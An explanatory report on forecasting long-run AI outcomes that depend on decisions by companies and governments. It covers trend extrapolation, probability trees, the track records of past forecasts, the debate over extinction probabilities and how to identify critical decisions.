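# Forecasting long-run AI outcomes that depend on collective decisions

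## Why trends are not enough when people can choose

Long-run AI forecasters estimate what artificial intelligence will be able to do years or decades from now, and how it will change the societies that build and use it. They survey researchers, run prediction markets, model the supply of computing power and extend measured trends. Much of this work concerns dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, compares the main methods. It reports that surveys, markets and computing models have all moved towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, the median date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

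Some questions about the future of AI, however, are mainly about what companies, governments and groups of governments will decide, rather than about dates. Examples include whether companies will build AI that outperforms every human expert as soon as they can or hold back, and whether the United States and China will agree on limits. A forecaster who only extrapolates trends leaves these decisions out or, more often, assumes their outcome without noticing.

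### What a trend can tell a forecaster

Trend extrapolation projects a measured quantity forward by assuming that its past pattern of growth will continue. A much-quoted example uses the time horizon, a measure from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes on its own in half of its attempts, where length is the time a human professional needs for the task. The newsletter Understanding AI lists these time horizons for software tasks: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023; 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024; 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and later points suggest a faster pace.

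If the horizon is h hours today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be h × 2^(t/d) hours. For example, a horizon that starts at 12 hours in February 2026 needs about 3.7 doublings to reach 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. It would get there in April 2028 if each doubling took seven months, or in May 2027 at an invented pace of four months. The date also depends on the starting estimate. The 12-hour estimate was twice the one for GPT-5.2, a model only two months older, and a forecaster who started from GPT-5.2 at the seven-month pace would get September 2028.

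Extrapolation starts from observed data and has worked reasonably well in neighbouring fields, with Moore's Law for computer chips the usual example. Its main weakness, as Sarma and colleagues point out, is that it assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Decisions can also break a trend. Sarma and colleagues list public backlash and regulation, along with technical limits and shortages of computing power, among the things that might end the present run of progress.

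AI trends already depend on people's decisions. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010 because companies kept paying for more of it. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were together spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure when Sarma and colleagues wrote. Extending that trend to 2030 assumes that boards will keep approving the budgets and that no government will step in. This is often a reasonable assumption, since a firm that fears falling behind its rivals tends to keep spending. It becomes less reliable as the trend continues, because more capable systems can give governments new reasons to act. A government with no interest in chatbots, for example, may take a great interest in a system that can break into its power grid.

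### Choice points and collective decisions

A choice point is a moment when an identifiable actor or group can take one of several live options, and the long-run outcome depends on which one they take. "Humanity" is not an identifiable actor, because a forecaster can't usefully ask what it will do by a given date. An option is live only if someone in office would consider it. Many hard-fought decisions, such as which of two similar models a company releases first, are not choice points because they probably make no difference twenty years later.

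A collective decision is one that takes effect only if several actors agree or act alike, such as a treaty or an industry-wide slowdown. A single AI company can decide to stop its own training runs, but several companies work close to the frontier, so the frontier will keep advancing if the others continue.

Forecasters can therefore use trends to estimate roughly when an option will become available, but they need to analyse people's choices separately to judge whether anyone will take it.

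The clearest case is automated AI research, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of developing better AI systems. It worries and excites people because better systems could do better research, which would yield still better systems. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study from METR, cites economic models in which such automation compresses many years of progress, at the current rate, into months. A capability trend helps to estimate when a company could hand most of its research to AI systems. Whether the company does so, under what safeguards, and whether its government allows it are separate questions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI that designs its own successor without human help) perhaps less than a year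 away. A few lines later he adds, "The labs could choose to stop." More data points would make his date more precise, but they would not show whether the labs will stop.

Choices also affect whether and when an AI capability changes society. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists, usually inside the company that developed it; people build it into products and use it at work; and society changes measurably. Electric power took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so past delays may be a poor guide, but developers can still withhold a model and regulators can still forbid a use. Because a capability can exist long before it has wide effects, a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

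Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The idea goes back to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, and modellers often express it as a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Because this second term describes an ability rather than an effect on the world, a superintelligence that never left a guarded data centre might transform very little, while less capable systems in every office and factory might transform a great deal. This report uses "superintelligence" in that narrow sense, although the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House,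 the American and Chinese presidents had agreed on the term.

### From branches to one number

Once a forecaster has found a choice point, they can describe the branches that follow from it and estimate how likely each one is.

A scenario is a detailed, internally consistent description of one possible future, with or without a probability attached. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, says that its AI scenarios clarify how different assumptions lead to different policy problems and do not predict a single outcome. *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, shows how much one decision can change what happens. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2040 because the American and Chinese governments act, and would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

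Probabilities come in two forms. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome given that some named event or decision occurs: "if the major powers sign an agreement, the chance of a good outcome is 70%." An unconditional forecast gives the probability of the outcome all things considered, including what people will decide. The law of total probability connects them. In words, the overall chance of an outcome is the chance of each branch multiplied by the chance of the outcome within that branch, added up over all the branches. In symbols, with G for the good outcome and A for the agreement:

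P(G) = P(A) × P(G | A) + P(not A) × P(G | not A)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula works for any number of branches, as long as they do not overlap and together cover every possibility.

In a small probability tree with invented numbers, a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the major powers sign an agreement on advanced AI by some date. She expects a good outcome in 70% of cases with the agreement and 40% without it.

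| Branch | Chance of the branch | Chance of a good outcome in it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| No agreement | 70% | 40% | 28% |
| Total | 100% | | 49% |

We can picture a hundred possible futures. Thirty have an agreement, and 21 of those turn out well. The other 70 have no agreement, and 28 of those turn out well, which makes 49 good futures in total.

Now suppose a colleague says 64%. The colleague may accept both the 70% and the 40% but think an agreement is 80% likely, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. Their dispute is then entirely about diplomacy, though it may look like a dispute about how dangerous AI is or whether engineers can make it safe. Evidence on how negotiations are going could help resolve it, whereas another safety benchmark would help only if it changed somebody's estimate of the 70%, the 40% or the odds of an agreement.

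The tree also limits how much the probability of an agreement can affect the forecast. With these branch figures, the overall chance of a good outcome is 40% plus 30 percentage points multiplied by the probability of an agreement, so it must lie between 40% and 70%. Anyone who puts it at 20% must disagree with at least one branch figure. People can also reach the same total from different assumptions. Someone who thinks an agreement is 90% likely, but would raise the chance of a good outcome only from 40% to 50%, also arrives at 49%.

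The most useful figure depends on who is using it. A small country with no seat at the talks has to plan around the 49%. A government that could sign the agreement cares more about the two branches, because its own choice helps decide which one comes true. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that telling an official an event has a 20% chance does not help much without information on whether any action would change that chance, and they want forecasters to build their work around conditional questions. However, the 30-point gap in the example may not equal the effect of an agreement, because governments may be more likely to sign in worlds that were already safer.

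### Where things stand in December 2026

The main actors face these decisions now, because AI research has sped up and they are openly discussing whether to slow it. METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It estimated that the models' benchmark scores have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), mostly because AI now helps with the research, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. During METR's review, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, in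 an essay of 12 September that Scripps News quoted in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him; President Trump and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. In November OpenAI published a record of its training progress, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped the field could agree on common limits, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, though The Straits Times, in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), noted Trump's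 reluctance to add guardrails that might make the US lose its lead. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month. Limiting what anyone may build would go much further than a warning channel, and trends cannot show whether the companies or the governments will agree to do so.

A forecaster first identifies the decisions the outcome depends on, estimates when each is due, and judges what the actors will do, separately and together. The forecaster then writes out the branches as scenarios and combines them into probabilities. Finally, the forecaster publishes the forecast in a form that others can score, and revises it as the decisions are made.

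## How reliable long-range forecasts have been

The evidence on how well people forecast decisions years in advance is thin and uneven. Specialists have done well at forecasting at least one kind of slow political change up to 25 years ahead, and past futurists were better at predicting technology's capabilities than society's response to it. Hardly anyone has yet tested long-range forecasts of government and company decisions about AI.

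### Why past exercises teach so little

Luke Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Open Philanthropy, 2019) describes his search for studies that had checked the accuracy of large numbers of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found a few and judged that all of them had serious flaws. He then commissioned a follow-up to one of the more transparent studies from the same researchers, with a target of at least 400 checked forecasts, but had trouble learning much from that too.

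Many old forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong. In 1964, for instance, somebody predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying what accuracy would count as reliable. More precise forecasts can also be hard to check. Researchers checking a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000 could not find a population count for exactly that year and had to guess.

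Even checkable forecasts seldom came with a probability. Nobody can calculate calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur, for a forecaster who wrote only "likely". If she was right half the time, she was well calibrated if she meant 50% but overconfident if she meant 90%. A forecaster can also get a high hit rate by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed some low figure. A hit rate therefore means little unless it is compared with that of a simple alternative method, and most exercises lacked that comparison.

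Muehlhauser also complains that forecasters had weak incentives to be accurate, because the organisers of even the most prominent exercises apparently never went back to check the forecasts. He adds that few studies could show why one group did better than another, and that it was unclear whether lessons from one kind of question applied to the questions Open Philanthropy faced as a funder.

Forecasts about decisions can avoid some of these faults. For example, public records usually show whether two named governments have signed a treaty by a given date. The lack of comparable past cases and the long wait to find out whether a forecast was right are harder to fix.

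### Political forecasts over 25 years

Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest to a fair test. Tetlock had collected thousands of political forecasts from experts since the 1980s. Most were about the next few years, but he had also asked some of the experts for forecasts 25 years ahead. Those came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

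In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with at least one test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In 1997 he added 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. He chose both topics because they change slowly but do change, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. Fifteen of the 47 people counted as experts on proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders.

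Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table compares the forecasters with a formula that assigned every question the true average frequency of change, a figure nobody could have known in advance.

| Questions | Years ahead | Share that came true | Formula | Non-experts | Experts |
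|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Proliferation experts did clearly better than other educated people. Over 25 years, they assigned an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9% to those that did not. Non-experts assigned 52% and 13%. When experts gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

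Experts on borders had no such advantage. They gave an average probability of 37% to the border changes that happened within 25 years and 14% to those that did not. Errors also grew about two and a half times faster with the length of the forecast on the border questions than on the nuclear ones.

The difference may come from the kind of decision. A single government decides to test a bomb, usually after years of preparation that specialists can watch, whereas a border change depends on at least two parties fighting or bargaining. If that explanation is right, forecasters should expect more success with the choices of one company or government than with collective decisions. However, Tetlock and colleagues did not test this explanation, and Iran, Iraq and Libya show that a visible weapons programme need not end in a declared bomb.

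Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status in the whole period, so the experts' advantage depends heavily on a handful of events, some of them counted in both rounds. The answer scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, so people who thought a risk was 3% had to round it to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they posed fairly easy questions in a calm period of history.

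Two of their other results are useful in practice. Averaging several people's forecasts beat the typical individual, and helped most at 25 years. People also tended to underestimate how risk builds up over time. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T years is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If a forecaster hypothetically gives a 3% chance each year that the major powers will agree to limit advanced AI, her 25-year estimate should be 1 − 0.97^25, or about 53%. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this formula requires. Someone who does the same with AI will underestimate the long-run chance of both agreements and disasters.

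### What futurists got right about technology and society

Predictions about inventions are more like today's predictions about AI than forecasts about borders or bombs are. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) commissioned the firm Arb Research to check predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because they were famous for their stories, not for the accuracy of their predictions. In about eight weeks, Arb went through 475 files, roughly a third of their non-fiction, and marked each prediction it found correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Karnofsky then counted the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

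Arb also separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would affect the economy or culture. Karnofsky published figures for all the predictions and for the first group, and subtracting one from the other gives the figures for the second. The percentages exclude ambiguous cases.

| Writer | Correct on technical capability | Correct on economy and culture |
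|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three did better on technology. In 1964 Asimov correctly expected that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books, but he wrongly expected land vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. The gap between the columns could partly reflect a difference in difficulty, since nobody matched the two groups of predictions for how surprising they were. Arb also dropped predictions that had nothing to do with technology, so the right-hand column provides little evidence about forecasts of treaties or elections.

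The scoring is open to dispute. A reader of Karnofsky's essay pointed out that Arb marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, even though Yuri Gagarin flew in 1961. Karnofsky also had a stake in the result, because he had been arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had told him that such predictions never work.

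Karnofsky concluded that the writers' record was respectable for people who were mostly guessing. The other checks he collected gave mixed results. About as many of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 came true as failed, but his failures for 2019 outnumbered his successes by almost three to one. A 2002 paper judged about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. Muehlhauser, who examined the book in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), read its language as claiming 90% to 95% confidence, which would make Kahn and Wiener badly overconfident. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident but points out that a 45% hit rate on interesting questions is still useful to someone who knows it is 45%.

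The programmer Dan Luu chose his sample differently in *Futurist predictions*, taking people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he thinks the overall record is quite bad and counts it as evidence against today's efforts to predict the distant future. Much of this dispute is about which futurists to include and how accurate their predictions must be to count as a good record. There is less disagreement that futurists have predicted technology better than social change. *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on one reader's impressions rather than a count, says past futurists had a fair sense of what would be technically feasible but were too optimistic about dates and had little ability to foresee long-term social consequences.

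### The record on AI so far

Dates for human-level AI have the worst record. In a 2015 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when it would arrive. Sarma and colleagues report that, in this analysis, experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to place the event 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were writing, a pattern known as the moving horizon. The data were limited, and most of the predictions were informal and loosely defined.

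Surveys since then have been larger, but their results have been unstable. In 2022 the median AI researcher in one large survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2060. In a similar survey a year later, the median was 2047. The 2023 survey's median for the "full automation of labor" was 2116. A 69-year gap between the answers to two such closely related questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the date. None of these dates has arrived, so the forecasts can't be scored yet, but a plan based on the 2022 median would have needed revision within a year.

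Forecasts with nearer deadlines are easier to check. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. As with the futurists' record, these rates are hard to interpret without knowing how surprising each prediction was, but they give a sense of how often one-year forecasts fail.

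On longer-range questions, experts can disagree widely even when the event is fairly well defined. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly asks experts about AI's abilities and effects. One question was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. If AI solves one by 2040, an answer of 81% will get a Brier score of 0.04 and an answer of 30% will get 0.49. If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.66 and 0.09. Either way, at least a quarter of the experts will do much worse than someone who always says 50%.

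The most thoroughly checked scenario is *AI 2027*, which AI Futures Project published in April 2025 as a story, with dates, of how AI might develop. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, compares the pace of real progress with the pace the scenario predicted for 2025. For example, if the scenario had a score rising to some level in six months and real models took ten (invented figures), progress would be at 60% of the predicted pace.

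Real progress was 58% to 66% as fast as in the scenario on their preferred measures, which group the predictions by type. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they think this method is a worse guide. The scenario was clearly wrong about SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix real software faults. It predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025, but progress was surprisingly slow.

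A forecast's grade depends on the measure chosen and on what people knew at the time. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog argues that the grade for "uplift" (how much AI speeds up programmers) may be too harsh. The scenario set the starting level too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced developers worked 19% slower with AI tools while believing they were faster. Uplift grew during 2025, but from a lower base.

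In *AI 2027*, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence happens in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, this step would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By this measure, a scenario that many readers had thought wildly aggressive was off by a year or two. However, the grading covers only 2025. The shortfall may have narrowed since then, because METR later estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, but the scenario also expected progress to speed up.

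The grades for 2025 mostly test how fast AI improved. They are a much weaker test of whether the scenario's governments and companies behave like real ones, because its most important decisions come later. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) gives a little evidence about institutions. It grades eight major predictions from a well-known 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027. It marks three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, would fade. The essay's geopolitical argument relied on this prediction, which depended on what companies would choose to release. One grader and eight predictions can't establish a pattern, but the error fits older evidence that people foresee capabilities more easily than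 what others will do with them.

### The case against extinction probabilities

Some forecasts will never have a track record. The main example is the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which people in the field often call "p(doom)". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on such numbers. They first argue that legitimacy requires a government to give people a justification they could reasonably accept when it restricts what they may do, for instance by banning the open release of AI models. A bare number, they say, doesn't provide one. They then consider three ways a forecaster might justify the number.

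Inductive forecasts start from past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always involves judgement, but for car accidents the choice changes the estimate only modestly. For extinction by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find no reference class close enough. People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

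Deductive forecasts start from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out a civilisation, even though they have never seen it happen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency and damage. AI forecasters have no equivalent observations or theory. Some researchers estimate the computing power needed for human-level AI by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far weaker than those about asteroids. The estimates also do not address loss of control.

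That leaves subjective probability, the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over several months, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, estimated various risks and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found ordinary speculation with no quantitative model behind it.

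A good record on other questions doesn't show that the estimate is reliable, they add, because scoring rules barely penalize forecasters who exaggerate very small risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event. Another also knows it but never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. With a floor of ε, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two forecasters apart with 95% confidence grows roughly as 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, or about a trillion forecasts for a 1% floor. The logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, still requires about 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million.

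Exaggeration can therefore go undetected. Narayanan and Kapoor see reasons to expect it, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

The best replies accept much of this but dispute what follows from it. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. They answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a state, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

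Sarma and colleagues suggest another approach, based on defence planning. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They ask whether it is plausible, how bad it would be and whether anyone is ready for it. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar approach when they recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates, but they require these policies to be worthwhile even if the risk turns out to be negligible. The commenter asked why a policy should not also have to work if the risk is high.

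In 1997, proliferation experts in a study by Tetlock and colleagues gave an average 11% chance of nuclear war by 2022, and non-experts gave 18%. No war came, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse for the same reasoning. Tetlock and colleagues favour the logarithmic score for catastrophes because society has more to fear from forecasters who dismiss a disaster than from those who overstate it. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this asymmetry because it encourages unsure forecasters to pick the higher number. Which error is worse depends on how damaging it is to act on a false alarm, and a scoring rule can't determine that.

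Their argument is also weaker for mid-range probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives 30% and another 70% for each of a series of similar, independent events that happen 30% of the time. After about fifteen events, the first has a 95% chance of being ahead on the Brier score. Forecasts about whether governments will sign an agreement, or whether a company will delay a release, are often in this range. Such decisions also have precedents, though imperfect ones, in earlier treaties and corporate promises. A forecaster can therefore defend a probability for a branch of the tree more easily than the probability of extinction within that branch.

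A second commenter raised a problem that affects every forecast in this report. The estimated chance of death by asteroid is lower if we assume that people would try to deflect one, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection programme because of that low estimate. With AI, people both cause the danger and try to prevent it, so a single p(doom) doesn't show what the forecaster assumed they would do. Conditional forecasts at least make that assumption explicit.

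### What a forecaster can lean on

If dates and extinction estimates are weak, other evidence is stronger. Sarma and colleagues rank the signals that people commonly use to judge how soon advanced AI will arrive:

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | More computing power does not guarantee more capability |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong together |
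| Estimates moving earlier across methods | High | Definitions differ and participants are not typical |
| Continued scaling laws | Medium | Assumes present methods keep working |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move them a lot |
| Effects on jobs and growth | Low | Economists disagree about how fast AI will spread |

Scaling laws are the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how often it has led to correct forecasts, so "high" means something weaker than it would in a table of past results. The signals are also only partly independent. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, so several methods can shift in the same direction for the same bad reason. Investment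 isn't fully independent of forecasts either, because the companies that spend the most also make some of the boldest predictions.

Evidence from economics supports the general preference for measured quantities. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) tested simple statistical models on 136 series of roughly 150 years each, such as growth and inflation in up to 18 countries. Each model produced a range meant to contain the true long-run average 68% of the time. For series that tend to return to a stable level, one of the simplest models did reasonably well. In half of the tests, its ranges contained the true average 61% to 80% of the time at 10 years and 53% to 78% of the time at 25 years. No model was well calibrated at 50 years.

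AI forecasters have much less to work with. The time-horizon trend goes back only to 2019, and the quantity it tracks is growing exponentially, with no stable level to return to. Forecasters can still use growth in computing power and investment to estimate when a capability might arrive, provided they give a range of years and don't build a plan around a single date.

Of the six signals, investment comes closest to measuring a company's intentions, since a board that has paid for a data centre has a reason to use it. None of the six directly measures what a government will decide. To forecast other decisions, a forecaster needs different evidence, starting with who can make each decision and what options those people have.

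## Finding the decisions on which the outcome turns

Companies, governments and courts make thousands of decisions about AI every year, and a probability tree has room for only a few of them. To choose, a forecaster first specifies the outcome and the date, because a decision that matters a lot for one outcome can be irrelevant to another. A ruling on whether firms may train models on copyrighted novels could reshape publishing for decades but give her almost no evidence about whether people will keep control of a superintelligence. For each candidate decision, she then asks who can make it, which options they might realistically choose, how much the outcome would differ between those options, and how hard the choice would be to reverse.

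### Testing a candidate

Political scientists ask similar questions about the past. They call a brief period a "critical juncture" when people's choices during it set an institution or a country on a course that is hard to leave later. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define it as a relatively short period with "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". Economic, cultural and organisational constraints on powerful people loosen during this period, so they have more options than usual. The period has to be short relative to how long its effects last, so a decade can be a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome one year later. A juncture may contain several decisions, and a forecaster needs to identify each one.

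Before concluding that "the market" or "society" will decide something about AI, a forecaster should check whether some official or executive has the power to decide it first. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers pick a side of the road. Chance gives one side a lead, and everyone else then chooses that side. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in Europe the authorities often made the choice. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it from Spain to Russia.

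A forecaster can judge which options are live by borrowing a rule for writing counterfactual history: consider only the alternatives that the actors had available, discussed and narrowly rejected. For a future decision, the equivalent is an option that somebody in office has proposed, has the legal power to take and could carry out in time. There are usually more than two such options; *AI 2040*, for instance, gives the American government five. Some options become live only after AI crosses a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which people are meant to change what they do.

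For the difference between options, Capoccia and Kelemen offer a score. Let P₀ be the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, P₁ its probability afterwards, T₀ the length of the juncture, and T₁ the time from its end to the outcome. Then:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

The score rises when the choice changes the probability a lot, leaves it close to 1, and has effects that last much longer than the choice itself. A decision that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores 0.33 on the first factor, and one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores 0.05. Capoccia and Kelemen intend the formula as an aid to thinking and don't expect historians to calculate it. The formula doesn't cover every branch, which forecasters need because they don't yet know which option the actors will take.

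How much of that difference lasts depends partly on how hard the decision is to reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of Britain's railways, where the Gauge Act of 1846 settled a commercial war over track width. Choices like this become hard to undo because people have spent money and built routines around them, even when the alternative was technically as good. Suppose a safety law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, but has a 50% chance of being repealed before it matters. If repeal would wipe out the benefit, the law's expected reduction in risk on the tree is 10 points.

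The table applies the questions to four candidates, with the long-run control of AI as the outcome. The entries are illustrative judgements.

| Candidate | Who can decide | Live options | Effect on the outcome | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on advanced AI | The American and Chinese governments | Sign, sign something weaker, keep talking, refuse | Possibly large | Either side can withdraw |
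| Automating most of a leading company's research | Its executives, unless a government steps in | Automate, automate in part, wait | Possibly large | Harder once rivals follow |
| Publishing the strongest model for anyone to download | The company's executives | Publish, delay, keep it private | Depends on what the model can do | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Releasing one of two similar models first | Product managers | Either | Close to none | Easy |

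Only the last candidate clearly fails. A forecaster would keep the publishing decision if the model could, for example, help an amateur make a pathogen, but would drop it if rivals had already published something equivalent.

### The danger of hindsight

Historians often start from a change and trace it back to the decisions behind it. Capoccia and Kelemen warn that this method misses occasions when change was possible but people narrowly rejected it, which they also count as critical junctures. Leaving these out biases the sample, so Capoccia's earlier work on Europe between the world wars included democracies that survived a crisis as well as those that collapsed.

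The same bias can mislead a forecaster looking for precedents. If she studies how four arms-control treaties came about, she may conclude that frightened governments usually reach an agreement. But if governments had seriously considered such a treaty twenty times (an invented figure), only four of those cases would have led to an agreement.

Hindsight also makes outcomes look like the result of steadily building pressure. Capoccia's *Critical Junctures*, a later handbook chapter, discusses the British Reform Act of 1832, which widened the right to vote. According to the historical study he relies on, demand for reform had existed since the mid-eighteenth century, rising in hard times and falling in good ones. The breakthrough came from political manoeuvres between 1827 and 1835, including personal choices by the leading politicians Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington. Someone who tracked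 only public pressure might have predicted reform several times before it happened.

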